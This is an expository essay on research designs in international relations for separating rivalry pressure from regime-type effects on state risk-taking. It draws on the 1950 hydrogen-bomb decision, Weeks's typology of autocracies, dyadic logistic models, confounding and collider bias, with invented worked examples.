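# Research designs for separating systemic pressure from regime effects in state risk-taking

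## The question and why comparing countries does not answer it

Political scientists have two broad explanations for why governments sometimes choose dangerous courses of action in war, diplomatic crises and weapons development. In the first, pressure from rivals leads a government that fears falling behind to accept dangers it would otherwise avoid, whoever leads it. The second points to the regime, meaning the institutions that determine who rules and who can stop the ruler. A leader who answers to voters, a legislature and courts may take risks less readily than one who answers to nobody. Both explanations have a long history in political philosophy, and both now appear in arguments about whether governments will take risks with artificial intelligence. They are hard to separate because states with different institutions usually also face different dangers.

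### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

On 31 January 1950 President Harry Truman met three advisers to decide whether the United States should try to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as the atomic bombs of 1945. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb five months earlier. The meeting lasted seven minutes. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon too, the advisers nodded, and he replied that in that case "we have no choice". The quotation comes from an assistant to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who probably heard it from Acheson. Coffey's *Building the hydrogen bomb* has Truman asking "What the hell are we waiting for?" instead. In both accounts, Truman had made up his mind before the meeting began.

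Rivalry seems to explain the episode well. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that the country must be "as completely armed as any possible enemy". Truman's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) publicly justified the decision by the duty to defend the country against any possible aggressor. Stalin's government, with very different institutions, meanwhile reached a parallel decision. Historians have found no sign that it hesitated, though Soviet accounts do not even give the date.

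American institutions still affected the decision. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, agreed that an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb would be wrong at that moment. *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes their report. Three of the five commissioners sided with the advisers, but they lost, and domestic politics may have been part of the reason. Coffey thinks that after a year of bad news Truman "just needed to look tough". The essay in The New York Review of Books argues that no president could have escaped heavy political damage if the United States had chosen not to build the bomb and the Soviet Union had then succeeded. If so, accountability to the public, which people usually expect to restrain leaders, pushed Truman toward the bomb. The public took almost no part in the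 debate, which a handful of officials and scientists conducted in secret.

Nobody can rerun 1950 with Stalin's institutions in Washington, or with Truman's institutions and no Soviet bomb, so researchers look for substitutes for those comparisons. *Systemic pressure* is the degree to which the power and conduct of a state's rivals push it toward risk, whatever its own institutions. The *regime effect* is the difference a state's political institutions make to its behaviour when systemic pressure is held constant. *Risk-taking* means choosing an option with a real chance of serious harm when a safer one is available.

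The last definition is hard to apply to Truman's case. Two of the scientific advisers, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge against developing the weapon, and they expected existing instruments to detect any test that broke it. The physicist Herbert York later compared the tests on both sides and concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear explosion and still caught up in time. On that evidence, a safer option existed, although nobody put it before the president. Strauss thought abstaining was the riskier choice because it might leave the Soviet government as the only owner of the weapon. A researcher who records the decision as risk-taking is therefore taking a position on what the safe choice was.

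### Waltz's images and Singer's levels

Waltz (1959) gave the distinction between pressure and regime its modern form in *Man, the State, and War*. He asked where political philosophers had located the major causes of war and sorted their answers into three "images". The first image places the causes in human nature and individual behaviour, the second in the internal structure of states, and the third in the system of states, which has no government above it. Regime effects belong to the second image and systemic pressure to the third.

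Waltz's example of second-image thinking is the British politician Richard Cobden, who told an audience in 1849 that the danger of war came from the despotisms of Russia and Austria, and that self-governing peoples would restrain their governments. A few years later Britain went to war with Russia, although nobody had attacked Britain. This counts against Cobden's claim, but a single war does not refute a claim about tendencies.

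Waltz illustrated the third image with an analogy to bank robbery. Wanting a million dollars does not make a person rob a bank, but if law enforcement weakens, more people will rob banks, and one can predict the increase without knowing who they will be. Similarly, the absence of a world government is a *permissive* cause, which explains why war can always happen. The *efficient* causes of a particular war are the aims and decisions of particular states and people. Sometimes the two kinds of cause nearly merge. A state may attack now because it fears what its rival could do in ten years, in which case the structure of the system creates the motive as well as the opportunity. Arms races largely follow this pattern.

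So Waltz thought an explanation needs all three images. Without the first and second, he wrote, "there can be no knowledge of the forces that determine policy", and without the third nobody can judge how much those forces matter. He also doubted that more data alone would settle disputes between people who favor different images. During the First World War, for example, most English liberals blamed the authoritarian character of the German state, while the writer G. Lowes Dickinson looked at the same events and blamed the international system.

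Singer (1961), in *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations*, treated the choice between studying the international system and studying individual states as one of method, and described the biases of each. Scholars who study the system as a whole tend to exaggerate its influence on states and to treat states as identical. Those who study states one at a time tend to exaggerate the differences between them, and to see virtues in their own nation and vices in its adversaries. This last bias is a risk in a literature where scholars living in democracies judge autocracies.

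Singer also asked whether outside forces act on a government directly or only as its leaders perceive them. A person who steps out of a tenth-storey window falls whatever he believes about gravity, but his beliefs strongly affect whether he steps out. The distinction matters for measuring systemic pressure because a count of a rival's warheads may rank the same years differently from a measure based on what leaders said they feared.

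### Three claims and one formula

Someone who holds that rivalry matters more than regime may mean any of three things. The statement may be about averages: a move from low to high pressure changes risk-taking more, on average, than a change of regime does. It may be the *override claim*, that under high systemic pressure the regime effect shrinks to almost nothing. Or it may only assert an *interaction*, a case in which the size of one cause's effect depends on the level of another. A simple formula keeps them apart:

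risk = a + bP + cR + dPR

Here risk is the percentage of occasions on which a state takes the risky option. P is 0 under low pressure and 1 under high pressure. R is 0 for a democracy and 1 for a *personalist regime*, an autocracy in which one leader controls policy, appointments and the security forces without an effective check by other elites. The number a is the democracy's risk under low pressure, b is what high pressure adds to it, c is the gap between the regimes under low pressure, and d is the change in that gap when pressure rises.

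To get the regime effect, subtract the democracy's risk from the personalist regime's risk at the same P:

(a + bP + c + dP) − (a + bP) = c + dP

Under the override claim, the effect of regime, c + dP, is therefore close to zero when P is high. When P equals 1, this means that d nearly cancels c. An interaction requires only that d differs from zero. The claim about averages compares the typical size of the effect of pressure, b + dR, with that of the effect of regime.

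Each claim can be true without the others. Suppose pressure raises a democracy's rate of risk-taking from 10% to 40% and a personalist regime's from 30% to 60%. Pressure has a larger effect than regime type (30 points against 20), but the gap between regimes stays at 20 points, so there is no interaction and no override. If the rates instead rise from 10% to 20% in the democracy and from 15% to 55% in the personalist regime, there is a strong interaction, but it contradicts the override claim because pressure widens the gap from 5 points to 35.

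Override can hold even when regime matters more on average. Suppose high pressure raises the democracy's rate of risk-taking from 10% to 40% and the personalist regime's from 35% to 41%, but only one year in ten brings high pressure. The gap between the regimes is one point under high pressure but 22.6 points averaged over all years, which is larger than the 18-point effect of pressure averaged over the two regimes. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another, yet much of the argument about "what really drives" states treats them as interchangeable.

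### A worked example

The table gives invented rates for the two regimes, with one further assumption: 80% of personalist state-years, but only 20% of democratic ones, fall under high pressure. (A state-year is one state in one year.)

| | Low pressure | High pressure | Share of years under high pressure | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 10% | 40% | 20% | 16% |
| Personalist regime | 30% | 45% | 80% | 42% |
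| Gap | 20 points | 5 points | | 26 points |

In the formula, a is 10, b is 30, c is 20 and d is −15, so the regime effect is 20 points under low pressure and 20 − 15 = 5 points under high pressure. Those 5 points still mean one extra gamble for every eight that a democracy would take, and a researcher should decide before seeing the data whether that counts as "almost nothing".

Weighting each rate by how often it applies gives a raw average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 for democracies and 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 45 = 42 for personalist regimes. The raw gap of 26 points is larger than the true gap at either level of pressure because it combines differences in regime with differences in surroundings. If democracies faced the same surroundings as personalist regimes, they would take the risky option 34% of the time. So 18 of the 26 points come from the surroundings and 8 from the regime.

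Raw averages can also hide a regime effect. If the shares were reversed, so that democracies spent 80% of their years under high pressure and personalist regimes 20%, the averages would be 34% and 33%. These are almost equal, even though the regime effect at each level of pressure is as large as before.

Adding a measure of pressure to the analysis is not enough either. Regression estimates the contribution of each factor with the others held fixed. With the original shares and equal numbers of state-years for both regimes, a regression that includes P and R but omits the PR term gives a regime gap of 12.5 points. This is the midpoint between the gaps of 20 and 5 points at the two levels of pressure, so it is wrong at both. Testing the override claim requires a separate estimate of the gap where pressure is high.

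### What stands in the way

In this example, pressure is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so produces a misleading association between them. Confounders are a persistent problem in research on regimes and war. The Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025) gives the example of trade. Pairs of democracies may also trade heavily with each other, and trade might itself keep the peace.

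Threat is an especially difficult confounder because it helps create regimes. Gourevitch (1978), in *The second image reversed*, argued that domestic structure may be a consequence of international politics as well as a cause of it, and contrasted England with Prussia. The Channel allowed England to rely on a navy instead of a large standing army. A ruler cannot easily turn a navy against the population, so constitutional government had room to develop. Prussia lay on an open plain among strong neighbours. In the seventeenth century its ruler persuaded the Estates, the representative assembly, to accept a standing army with its own financing under his direct control, and the army and the Crown dominated the state from then on. Anyone who later attributed the difference between English caution and Prussian aggression to parliament would be counting some of the Channel's effect as parliament's.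 Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, suggests that territorial threat may similarly produce both military rule and belligerence in modern states.

Gourevitch wrote that external threats short of occupation leave "some leeway" in the kind of regime a state develops. Poland was about as exposed as Prussia but never built a centralised absolutist state. This leeway makes research possible because it allows different regimes to exist under similar pressure. But three neighbours partitioned Poland in the eighteenth century, and a state that disappears contributes no further observations, so the record over-represents regimes that survived the pressure.

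Causation also runs from regimes to threats. The political scientist John Owen, as summarised by the Democracy Action Lab, argued that liberal states trust states they perceive as liberal and regard illiberal ones as potential threats. In the hydrogen-bomb debate, Strauss told Truman that "a government of atheists" would not give up the weapon on moral grounds, so his estimate of the Soviet threat included an opinion of the Soviet regime. A personalist leader may also provoke neighbours into arming. Pressure is then a *post-treatment variable*, meaning that it results from the cause under study, here the regime, and controlling for it distorts the estimate of the regime's total effect.

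If personalist leaders cause all of their extra pressure themselves, the 26-point difference in the table correctly measures the total increase in risk-taking that a personalist regime causes, through both its readiness to gamble and the hostility it provokes. The regime effect, which compares regimes at equal pressure, is still 20 or 5 points. If the pressure existed before the regime, 26 points is the wrong estimate even of the total. The table is the same in both cases, so only evidence about timing and causes can distinguish them.

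The remaining obstacle is that only two states raced for the hydrogen bomb. One was a democracy and the other a personalist regime, but the democracy was also richer and well ahead in atomic weapons. With two cases, researchers cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of regime. Adding more years of the same race helps less than one might hope, because each state's conduct creates the pressure on the other, and each year's decisions depend heavily on the previous year's.

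By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a researcher needs about 60 independent observations of each regime to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 30%, and about 1,500 of each to distinguish 40% from 45%. The override claim concerns the small gap under high pressure, but great-power races, including the one over AI, have only a handful of competitors. Finding no regime gap among so few states does not show that the gap is near zero.

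The research designs differ in what they hold constant. Comparisons of many pairs of states control for the threats and capabilities that researchers can measure. Studies of one state over time control for its permanent characteristics. Natural experiments hold constant the institutions that a rival's sudden breakthrough leaves unchanged. Process tracing keeps the decision fixed while the researcher tests rival explanations of it. Laboratory experiments hold constant everything except the condition that the experimenter assigns.

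## Comparing many pairs of states

Only two states raced for the hydrogen bomb, but the world now has more than 190 states, which form about 18,000 pairs. Political scientists look for regime effects in this larger set of cases by listing every pair in every year, noting which pairs came into conflict, and testing whether regimes still predict conflict after controlling for the dangers each state faced. Much of the statistical evidence on regimes and war comes from such studies.

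### The unit and the model

The basic record is the *dyad-year*, one pair of states in one year, such as India and Pakistan in 1999. To study who starts a conflict, researchers split it into two *directed dyad-years*. One marks India as the possible initiator and Pakistan as the target, and the other reverses the roles. An undirected record shows only that the two states clashed, so researchers cannot use it to tell a reckless government from its victim. Undirected data suit questions about pairs, such as whether two democracies fight each other, but the regime effect concerns one state's behaviour, so studying it requires directed data.

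With 150 states, a single year gives 150 × 149 = 22,350 directed dyad-years, and half a century gives more than a million. Most are pairs like Bolivia and Nepal, which have neither the means nor a reason to fight each other. Many researchers therefore keep only pairs that share a border or include a major power. This removes many irrelevant pairs, but it also drops some real disputes and limits the findings to states that already had an opportunity to fight.

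The researcher then chooses an outcome, a measure of regime, a measure of threat and a statistical model. The usual model is logistic regression, which suits outcomes that either happen or do not:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂V + β₃RV + controls

Here p is the probability that the possible initiator starts a dispute in that year. R is 1 for a personalist regime and 0 for a democracy, and V is 1 if the two states are rivals. The controls usually include relative power, alliances, distance and the time since the pair last clashed, which matters because states that fought recently are more likely to fight again.

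The coefficients are in logarithms of odds, which few people can interpret directly. The terms that apply are added up, e raised to that sum gives the odds, and the odds divided by one plus the odds give the probability. For example, with invented values of β₀ = −7, β₁ = 0.7, β₂ = 3 and β₃ = 0, the sum for a democracy facing a state that is not its rival is −7, which gives a probability of 0.09% a year. For a personalist regime facing a non-rival, the sum is −6.3 and the probability is 0.18%. Against a rival, the probability is 1.80% for the democracy and 3.56% for the personalist regime.

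A newspaper could report the same coefficient as showing that personalist regimes are "twice as likely to start disputes" or that they are 0.09 percentage points more likely to do so against an ordinary neighbour. A good study therefore gives the probabilities as well as the ratio.

### What the outcomes record

The most common outcome is the *militarized interstate dispute*, a recorded episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The standard list, from the Correlates of War project, begins in 1816 and ranges from seizures of fishing boats to the world wars. The project records which side took the first military action, but a government may move first because it expects an attack, so the initiator is not always the aggressor.

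The International Crisis Behavior project records crises, which are more serious than most disputes but much rarer, with about 500 since the end of the First World War. It counts a state as in crisis when its leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and an increased probability of fighting. The project also identifies who triggered each crisis. Because the definition depends on what leaders perceive, the data may omit a provocation that a leader dismisses.

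Other researchers record when states began to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, and some have linked pursuit to personalist rule. Pursuing a bomb looks more like risk-taking than seizing a trawler does, since it can bring sanctions or a preventive attack. But a weapons programme needs engineers, money and fissile material, so a reckless leader of a very poor country appears cautious in these data. A state under an ally's nuclear protection may also not want a programme.

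All three outcomes depend on willingness to take risks and on the opportunity and capability to act. Suppose two leaders are equally willing to use force, and each does so at one opportunity in ten. If the first has ten opportunities in a decade and the second has two, the first will start five times as many disputes on average. A regime with many weak neighbours or a large navy will look belligerent for that reason alone.

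A recorded dispute may also carry little risk of serious harm to the state that starts it, as when a great power threatens a small island. Meanwhile, a government with a reputation for recklessness may get what it wants without making a threat at all. Researchers can reduce these problems by counting only disputes between states of similar strength, or only those that caused deaths, but both restrictions leave fewer cases.

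### What counts as a personalist regime

The older measures of regime place states on a scale from autocracy to democracy. The Polity project's scores run from −10 to +10 and combine how a country selects its executive, what constrains the executive and how far citizens can take part in politics. The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, surveys country experts and combines their answers statistically into indices that run from 0 to 1. Both work well for comparing democracies with all other states, but less well for comparing autocracies with each other. Autocracies cluster at the bottom of the scale, so a dictator whose colleagues can remove him may receive almost the same score as one whose colleagues cannot.

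Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz classify autocracies by who controls policy and appointments: a party, the military, a royal family or a single leader. Their categories differ from everyday labels. Geddes, Frantz and Wright's *Military Rule* (2014) uses "military rule" for both government by a junta that represents the officer corps and government by one military strongman. A junta can restrain its chairman, but a strongman has often escaped his fellow officers' control. A study that codes every ruler in uniform as "military" therefore averages over this difference, which matters for a regime effect.

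The Geddes typology assigns each regime a single type for its whole life. The Soviet Union and Communist China count as party regimes, so Stalin and Mao fall into the same category as the committees that followed them. The political scientist Jessica Weeks instead built an index of personalism from answers Geddes had collected to eight yes-or-no questions about each regime. Stalin and Mao count as personalist on this index, whose items include whether access to high office depended on the leader's favour and whether the leader personally controlled the security forces.

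The choice to classify Stalin and Mao as party or personalist leaders affects the results because they had many disputes and governed for many years, including about 36 state-years after 1945. In an invented example, party regimes started 60 disputes in 1,000 state-years (6%) and personalist regimes started 50 in 500 (10%). If Stalin and Mao started 20 of the party regimes' disputes, reclassifying the two leaders as personalist changes the rates to 4.1% and 13.1%. This change in classification alone more than doubles the gap.

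The index fits the definition of a personalist regime better than a fixed label does. Its weakness is that experts answer its questions after the events. An expert who knows that a leader launched a disastrous war against advice may be more likely to record that nobody could restrain him. The index would then partly reflect the risk-taking it is used to explain.

### Measuring threat

A *rivalry* is a lasting relationship in which two states treat each other as threatening competitors. One way to identify rivalries is to count disputes. Under a common rule, a pair is an enduring rivalry once it has had at least six disputes within about twenty years. The rule is objective and easy to repeat, but it uses disputes, the outcome being studied, to measure rivalry, the cause.

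This is a serious problem for testing the override claim. Suppose every state in a sample faces the same threat, and that each year a democracy has a 10% chance of starting a dispute and a personalist regime has a 30% chance. Over twenty years, only about 1% of the democracies would reach six disputes, compared with 58% of the personalist regimes. Those few democracies would have unusually violent records, so the average yearly rates within the list would be about 31% and 37%. The true gap is 20 percentage points, but the gap among "rivals" is only 6, and a careless researcher would conclude that rivalry had nearly erased the regime effect.

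The alternative is to identify rivals by whom leaders regarded as enemies. William Thompson used diplomatic histories to compile a list of such strategic rivals, which includes pairs of states even in years when they did nothing to each other. This avoids the circular definition, but it does not completely separate threat from regime, because leaders' perceptions may depend on the other side's institutions, as Strauss's opinion of Soviet atheists did.

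Power indices use material facts. The Correlates of War index averages a state's shares of the world total for six things: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A state with shares of 20%, 10%, 12%, 15%, 8% and 25% would score 15%. The index measures a neighbour's capabilities, not its intentions. Canada, for example, borders the United States, one of the most powerful states in history, but does not arm as Pakistan does beside India. Governments also choose their military personnel and spending partly in response to threat, so a neighbour's score can be a post-treatment variable.

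Shared borders are harder for a government to influence than the other measures of pressure, which makes them attractive as a control. But they rarely change, and they measure the opportunity to fight at least as much as the pressure to do so. These measures have different faults, so a regime effect that persists whether the control is a list of perceived rivals, a power index or a count of borders deserves more confidence than one that appears with only one of them.

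### Weeks on four kinds of autocracy

The best-known study of this type to distinguish among autocracies is *Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks 2012). It sorts them into four types by whether other elites could hold the leader to account and whether those elites were civilians or soldiers.

| | Elites can hold the leader to account | Leader faces no effective check |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Machine | Boss |
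| Military | Junta | Strongman |

Bosses and strongmen are personalist regimes. The proposed mechanism has two parts. First, where insiders can remove a leader, he may lose his job after a failed war. When Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, for example, they counted the Cuban missile crisis among his failures. Second, accountability restrains a leader only if the people he answers to dislike war. Civilian officials have reason to worry about the losses it brings. Military officers, in Weeks's account, learn through their training to "view force as a routine and appropriate policy option" and to distrust diplomacy, so a junta's leader answers to people who may want him to fight.

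Weeks argues that a personalist boss is more dangerous than a machine for two reasons. Nobody can reliably stop him if he is belligerent, and personalist leaders tend to have a taste for force, since a cautious person rarely seizes sole control of a country.

Weeks expected machines to start no more disputes than democracies, and the other three types to start more than either. Weeks had little theoretical basis for predicting whether juntas or personalist regimes would start more. The analysis used directed dyad-years from 1946 to 1999, with the initiation of a militarized dispute as the outcome, and controlled for strategic conditions including relative power, alliances and geography. As expected, machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies, while juntas, bosses and strongmen were more so.

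This is evidence that regime type affects risk-taking at similar levels of *measured* pressure, and that the effect comes more from checks on the leader than from elections. The finding about machines is weaker than it sounds, because the study only failed to detect a difference between them and democracies. The study also averages the regime effect over calm and dangerous surroundings, so an effect that was large in calm years and absent in dangerous ones could produce the same estimate.

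Peceny and Butler (2004), in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, found a similar pattern using Geddes's own types. They compared military, personalist, single-party and hybrid regimes, and found that single-party regimes were less likely to start disputes with many of the other types of autocracy, while personalist regimes started more disputes. This typology counts Stalin's and Mao's disputes under single-party regimes, so Weeks's reclassification of the two leaders cannot be the only source of the pattern. Peceny and Butler also found that personalist regimes were more often the targets of disputes. A count of disputes cannot show whether this is because their leaders provoke attacks or because the regimes are in more dangerous neighbourhoods, as Kim suggests military regimes are.

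*Checks and Balances*, a chapter in an online textbook on conflict data, reanalyzes Weeks's regime categories with a different design and finds a less clear pattern. It combines the categories with estimates of how willing each leader was to use force. Each observation covers one leader in one year, so the data contain no information about the target. In the raw rates, bosses and strongmen start the most disputes, democracies start few, and juntas and machines fall in between. A leader's willingness to use force makes almost no difference to the probability of a dispute in democracies, juntas and strongman regimes, but it makes a clear difference in boss regimes and in machines, which Weeks had expected to restrain their leaders best.

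Weeks compared how often regimes start disputes, while the chapter compared how steeply disputes rise with the leader's willingness, so the chapter's result is not necessarily contrary to Weeks, as the chapter treats it. Strongman regimes can start many disputes yet show little increase with willingness if nearly all strongmen are willing to fight. In Weeks's theory, personalist regimes are also dangerous partly because they select belligerent leaders. That makes a leader's willingness a post-treatment variable, and holding it constant removes part of the regime's effect. The chapter also acknowledges that a directed dyadic analysis with more controls might give a different result. The reanalysis casts doubt on the claim that machines restrain a determined leader, but it is only weak evidence against the claim that they start fewer disputes than boss regimes.

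A regime may also behave differently toward different opponents. Perry (2021), in *Credible Autocracies*, studied pairs of autocracies with strong ruling parties, whose institutions may make their promises to each other more believable. Such pairs were 44% less likely to enter a dispute than mixed pairs, in which party strength differed. Pairs in which both states had strong legislatures were 54% less likely to enter a dispute than pairs in which legislative strength differed. But a democracy paired with a strongly institutionalised autocracy was 61% more likely to enter one than a mixed pair.

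This last figure matters for predictions about particular rivals. A contributor to a 2016 H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Weeks's later book inferred from its argument that the United States and China should be unlikely to fight each other. This inference assumes that a restrained state is restrained toward every other state. Perry's result suggests that a party regime can be restrained toward other party regimes and less so toward a democracy. The inference also holds only if China remains a machine, and the index can move a country to another category when its leader escapes the party's control.

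### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

No list of controls can include everything, but researchers can calculate how strong an omitted factor would have to be to explain their result away. The method dates from the 1950s, when some scientists suggested that an unknown trait might cause people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues replied in 1959 with a simple inequality.

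Suppose smoking is harmless and the hidden trait does all the damage. People with the trait have a cancer risk of r₁ and people without it have a lower risk of r₀. The trait occurs in a share q₁ of smokers and a smaller share q₀ of non-smokers. The ratio of the two groups' cancer rates is then:

[r₀ + q₁(r₁ − r₀)] / [r₀ + q₀(r₁ − r₀)]

The ratio is largest, at q₁/q₀, when r₀ is zero, because adding the same r₀ to the top and bottom pulls it toward one. If smokers have nine times the cancer rate of non-smokers, the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found a trait like that.

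Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, applied this kind of reasoning to the finding that democracies rarely fight one another. They calculated that a confounder would have to be 47 times more prevalent in democratic dyads than in others to overturn the negative association between democracy and conflict. Trade, alliances and other commonly proposed confounders fall far short of that threshold. By their measure, the association is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

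The appendix to *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* repeats the analysis by period and with two codings of joint democracy, and the results vary. One candidate, financial openness in the 1980s, was strong enough to explain the association between joint democracy and disputes under one coding. Under the other coding, joint democracy had no association with deadly disputes in that decade. For wars between 1990 and 1992, the strength required to explain the association is infinite because the calculation divides by zero. War is so rare that a few years without one between democracies can produce a very large ratio.

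Imai and Lo's result makes it very hard to attribute the democratic peace to an overlooked factor, but it does not show that democracies are cautious toward every rival. Suppose a democracy has ten democratic neighbours and ten autocratic ones. It never starts disputes with the democracies, but each year it has a 4% chance of starting one with each autocracy. An autocracy in the same place has a 2% chance with every neighbour. Both states start disputes at the same average rate, but the democracy is twice as likely to start one with an autocratic neighbour. Rasler and Thompson (2001), in *Rivalries and the Democratic Peace in the Major Power Subsystem*, found a partly similar pattern in real data, with mixed pairs of major powers more prone to conflict than pairs of democracies or pairs of autocracies.

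The figure of 47 also does not apply to the difference between personalist regimes and others. If a study finds that personalist regimes start twice as many disputes, Cornfield's inequality requires only that a confounder be at least twice as common among them. Threat is a plausible candidate. Hauenstein, Smith and Souva (2021), in *Democracy, external threat, and military spending*, found that autocracies were nearly twice as likely as democracies to face a significant external threat. If threat is present in 40% of personalist dyad-years and 20% of democratic ones, multiplies the rate of disputes by 20, and regime has no effect, then the personalist average is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 = 8.6 times the rate without threat, and the democratic average is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 = 4.8 times. The ratio between them is 1.8. Controlling for threat should remove most of this difference, but only to the extent that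 threat is measured well.

### Testing the override claim

In the logistic model, the interaction term β₃RV corresponds to dPR in the earlier formula, with rivalry as the measure of pressure. The override claim therefore predicts that β₁ + β₃ is close to zero. If only β₃ is zero, the regime multiplies the odds of a dispute by the same amount for rivals and non-rivals.

Keep the earlier invented coefficients and compare β₃ = 0 with β₃ = −0.6:

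| | Not rivals | Rivals, β₃ = 0 | Rivals, β₃ = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.09% | 1.80% | 1.80% |
| Personalist regime | 0.18% | 3.56% | 1.98% |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.09 | 1.76 | 0.19 |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

In the middle column the interaction term is zero, yet the gap in percentage points is about 19 times as large among rivals as among other states. In the last column rivalry reduces the ratio from 2.0 to 1.1, which most people would call an override, but the gap in percentage points still doubles because disputes between rivals are so much more common. A researcher who reports only whether β₃ is statistically significant has therefore not tested the claim. Testing it requires the predicted probabilities for both regimes under high threat, with the uncertainty around the difference.

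That uncertainty is usually large because it depends on the number of disputes, not the number of dyad-years. When disputes are rare, the standard error of the regime coefficient among rivals is roughly the square root of 1/m + 1/n, where m and n are the numbers of disputes that the two regimes started with rivals. Suppose a data set of 100,000 dyad-years contains 20 such disputes by democracies and 30 by personalist regimes. The standard error is about 0.29, so an estimate of 0.1 has a 95% interval from −0.47 to 0.67. Personalist regimes' odds of starting a dispute with a rival could then be anywhere from 37% lower than democracies' odds to nearly twice as high. To narrow the interval to about 20% either way, the researcher would need about 190 disputes by each regime. Even that number assumes that disputes are independent, which they are not, because one coalition war can appear in the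 data as dozens of clashes between pairs.

Some combinations of regime and rivalry hardly exist. Hensel, Goertz and Diehl (2000), in *The Democratic Peace and Rivalries*, found only one enduring rivalry between states that were democratic throughout. One case is too few to estimate how joint democracy works in long rivalries. The override claim about a single state's regime is easier to study, because democracies have had many autocratic rivals. But testing it requires comparing democracies and personalist regimes that face the same kind of opponent, which leaves fewer cases.

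Hensel, Goertz and Diehl found rivalries that passed through both democratic and non-democratic periods. Disputes in these rivalries were significantly less frequent while both states were democracies, and this pacifying effect seemed to grow stronger over time. This counts against the view that systemic pressure generally overrides regime effects, since enduring rivals are under pressure almost by definition. The difference was much smaller in shorter rivalries, which should involve less pressure, whereas an override predicts a larger difference there. However, this evidence concerns pairs of democracies, and a democracy that faces a personalist rival gets no such benefit.

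Rasler and Thompson compared rivalry and joint democracy as predictors of disputes and wars among major powers from 1816 to 1992. Both helped to predict them, and a model with both did better than a model with either alone. Rivalry was the stronger predictor, though its advantage shrank over time. This supports the claim that pressure matters more than regime on average. It is poor support for the override claim, because adding joint democracy to a model with rivalry still improved the prediction.

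Military budgets show the clearest pattern of the kind the override claim predicts. Using data from 1952 to 2000, Hauenstein, Smith and Souva found that among states without a significant external threat, democracies spent considerably less on their armed forces than autocracies. Among states that faced a significant threat, democracies did not spend less. Earlier studies had found that democracies spent less on average, even after controlling for threat, which Hauenstein and colleagues attribute to far fewer democracies facing high threat. A model without an interaction between regime type and threat averages the large gap at low threat with the near-zero gap at high threat.

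Their units are single states rather than pairs, and their outcome, military spending, is an imperfect measure of risk-taking. A large army may be a risk, because it can provoke a neighbour, or a precaution against attack. Two governments with equally large military budgets can also differ in what they are prepared to do with the army, so systemic pressure could override regime effects on spending even if regime type has a large effect on the decision to attack.

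## Controlling for threat without removing the effect of the regime

A researcher who omits threat from a statistical comparison of states attributes effects of a state's surroundings to its regime. But if the measure of threat is something the regime helps to cause, such as its quarrels with neighbours, controlling for it removes part of the regime's effect. Two studies of autocracies tried to avoid both errors and chose opposite controls.

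The right control depends partly on which effect the researcher wants to estimate. The *total effect* of personalist rule includes the risks a leader takes because of hostility he provoked, and the regime effect excludes them. A control that suits one estimate can bias the other, and a badly chosen control can bias both.

### An example with known answers

Imagine 200 states, half in dangerous neighbourhoods and half in quiet ones. The dangerous neighbourhoods contain 60 personalist regimes and 40 democracies, and the quiet ones contain 20 personalist regimes and 80 democracies. In dangerous neighbourhoods, every personalist regime and half of the democracies have a rival. In quiet neighbourhoods, half of the personalist regimes and none of the democracies have one. Personalist leaders in this example pick quarrels, which raises their states' chance of having a rival by 50 percentage points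 in both kinds of neighbourhood.

Suppose every state has a baseline 5% chance of taking the risky option in a given year. A dangerous neighbourhood adds 10 percentage points, a rival adds 10, and personalist rule directly adds 5. The total effect of personalist rule is 10 points, because it also gives half of personalist regimes a rival they would not otherwise have had, which adds an average of 5 points.

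| States compared | Personalist regimes | Democracies | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 26.3% | 10% | 16.3 |
| Dangerous neighbourhood | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Quiet neighbourhood | 15% | 5% | 10 |
| With a rival | 28.6% | 25% | 3.6 |
| Without a rival | 10% | 7% | 3 |
| Dangerous neighbourhood and a rival | 30% | 25% | 5 |
| Quiet neighbourhood and no rival | 10% | 5% | 5 |

Controlling for the neighbourhood gives the total effect, and controlling for both the neighbourhood and rivalry gives the regime effect. Controlling for rivalry alone gives neither. The resulting estimate of 3 to 3.6 points is too low even for the regime effect, because it compares personalist regimes with democracies that are, on average, in more dangerous neighbourhoods. Every democracy with a rival lives in a dangerous neighbourhood, while 10 of the 70 personalist regimes with a rival live in quiet ones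 and caused their rivalries themselves. This is *collider bias*, which arises when a researcher holds constant something that two other factors both cause. Here, the regime and the neighbourhood both cause rivalry.

The error can make systemic pressure appear to override the effect of the regime. In this example, personalist rule adds the same 5 points everywhere, so pressure does not override its effect. But a researcher who found a gap of 10 points after controlling for the neighbourhood, and then a gap of only 3.6 points among states with rivals, might well conclude that rivalry had removed most of the regime effect.

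### Military rule and contested borders

Weeks and others had reported that military autocracies start more disputes than civilian ones. Scholars had attributed this to the officers' training, their fear of prison or death after losing power, or their weak hold on society, which might tempt them to rally support through conflict. Kim suspected that dangerous surroundings produced both the military government and the disputes.

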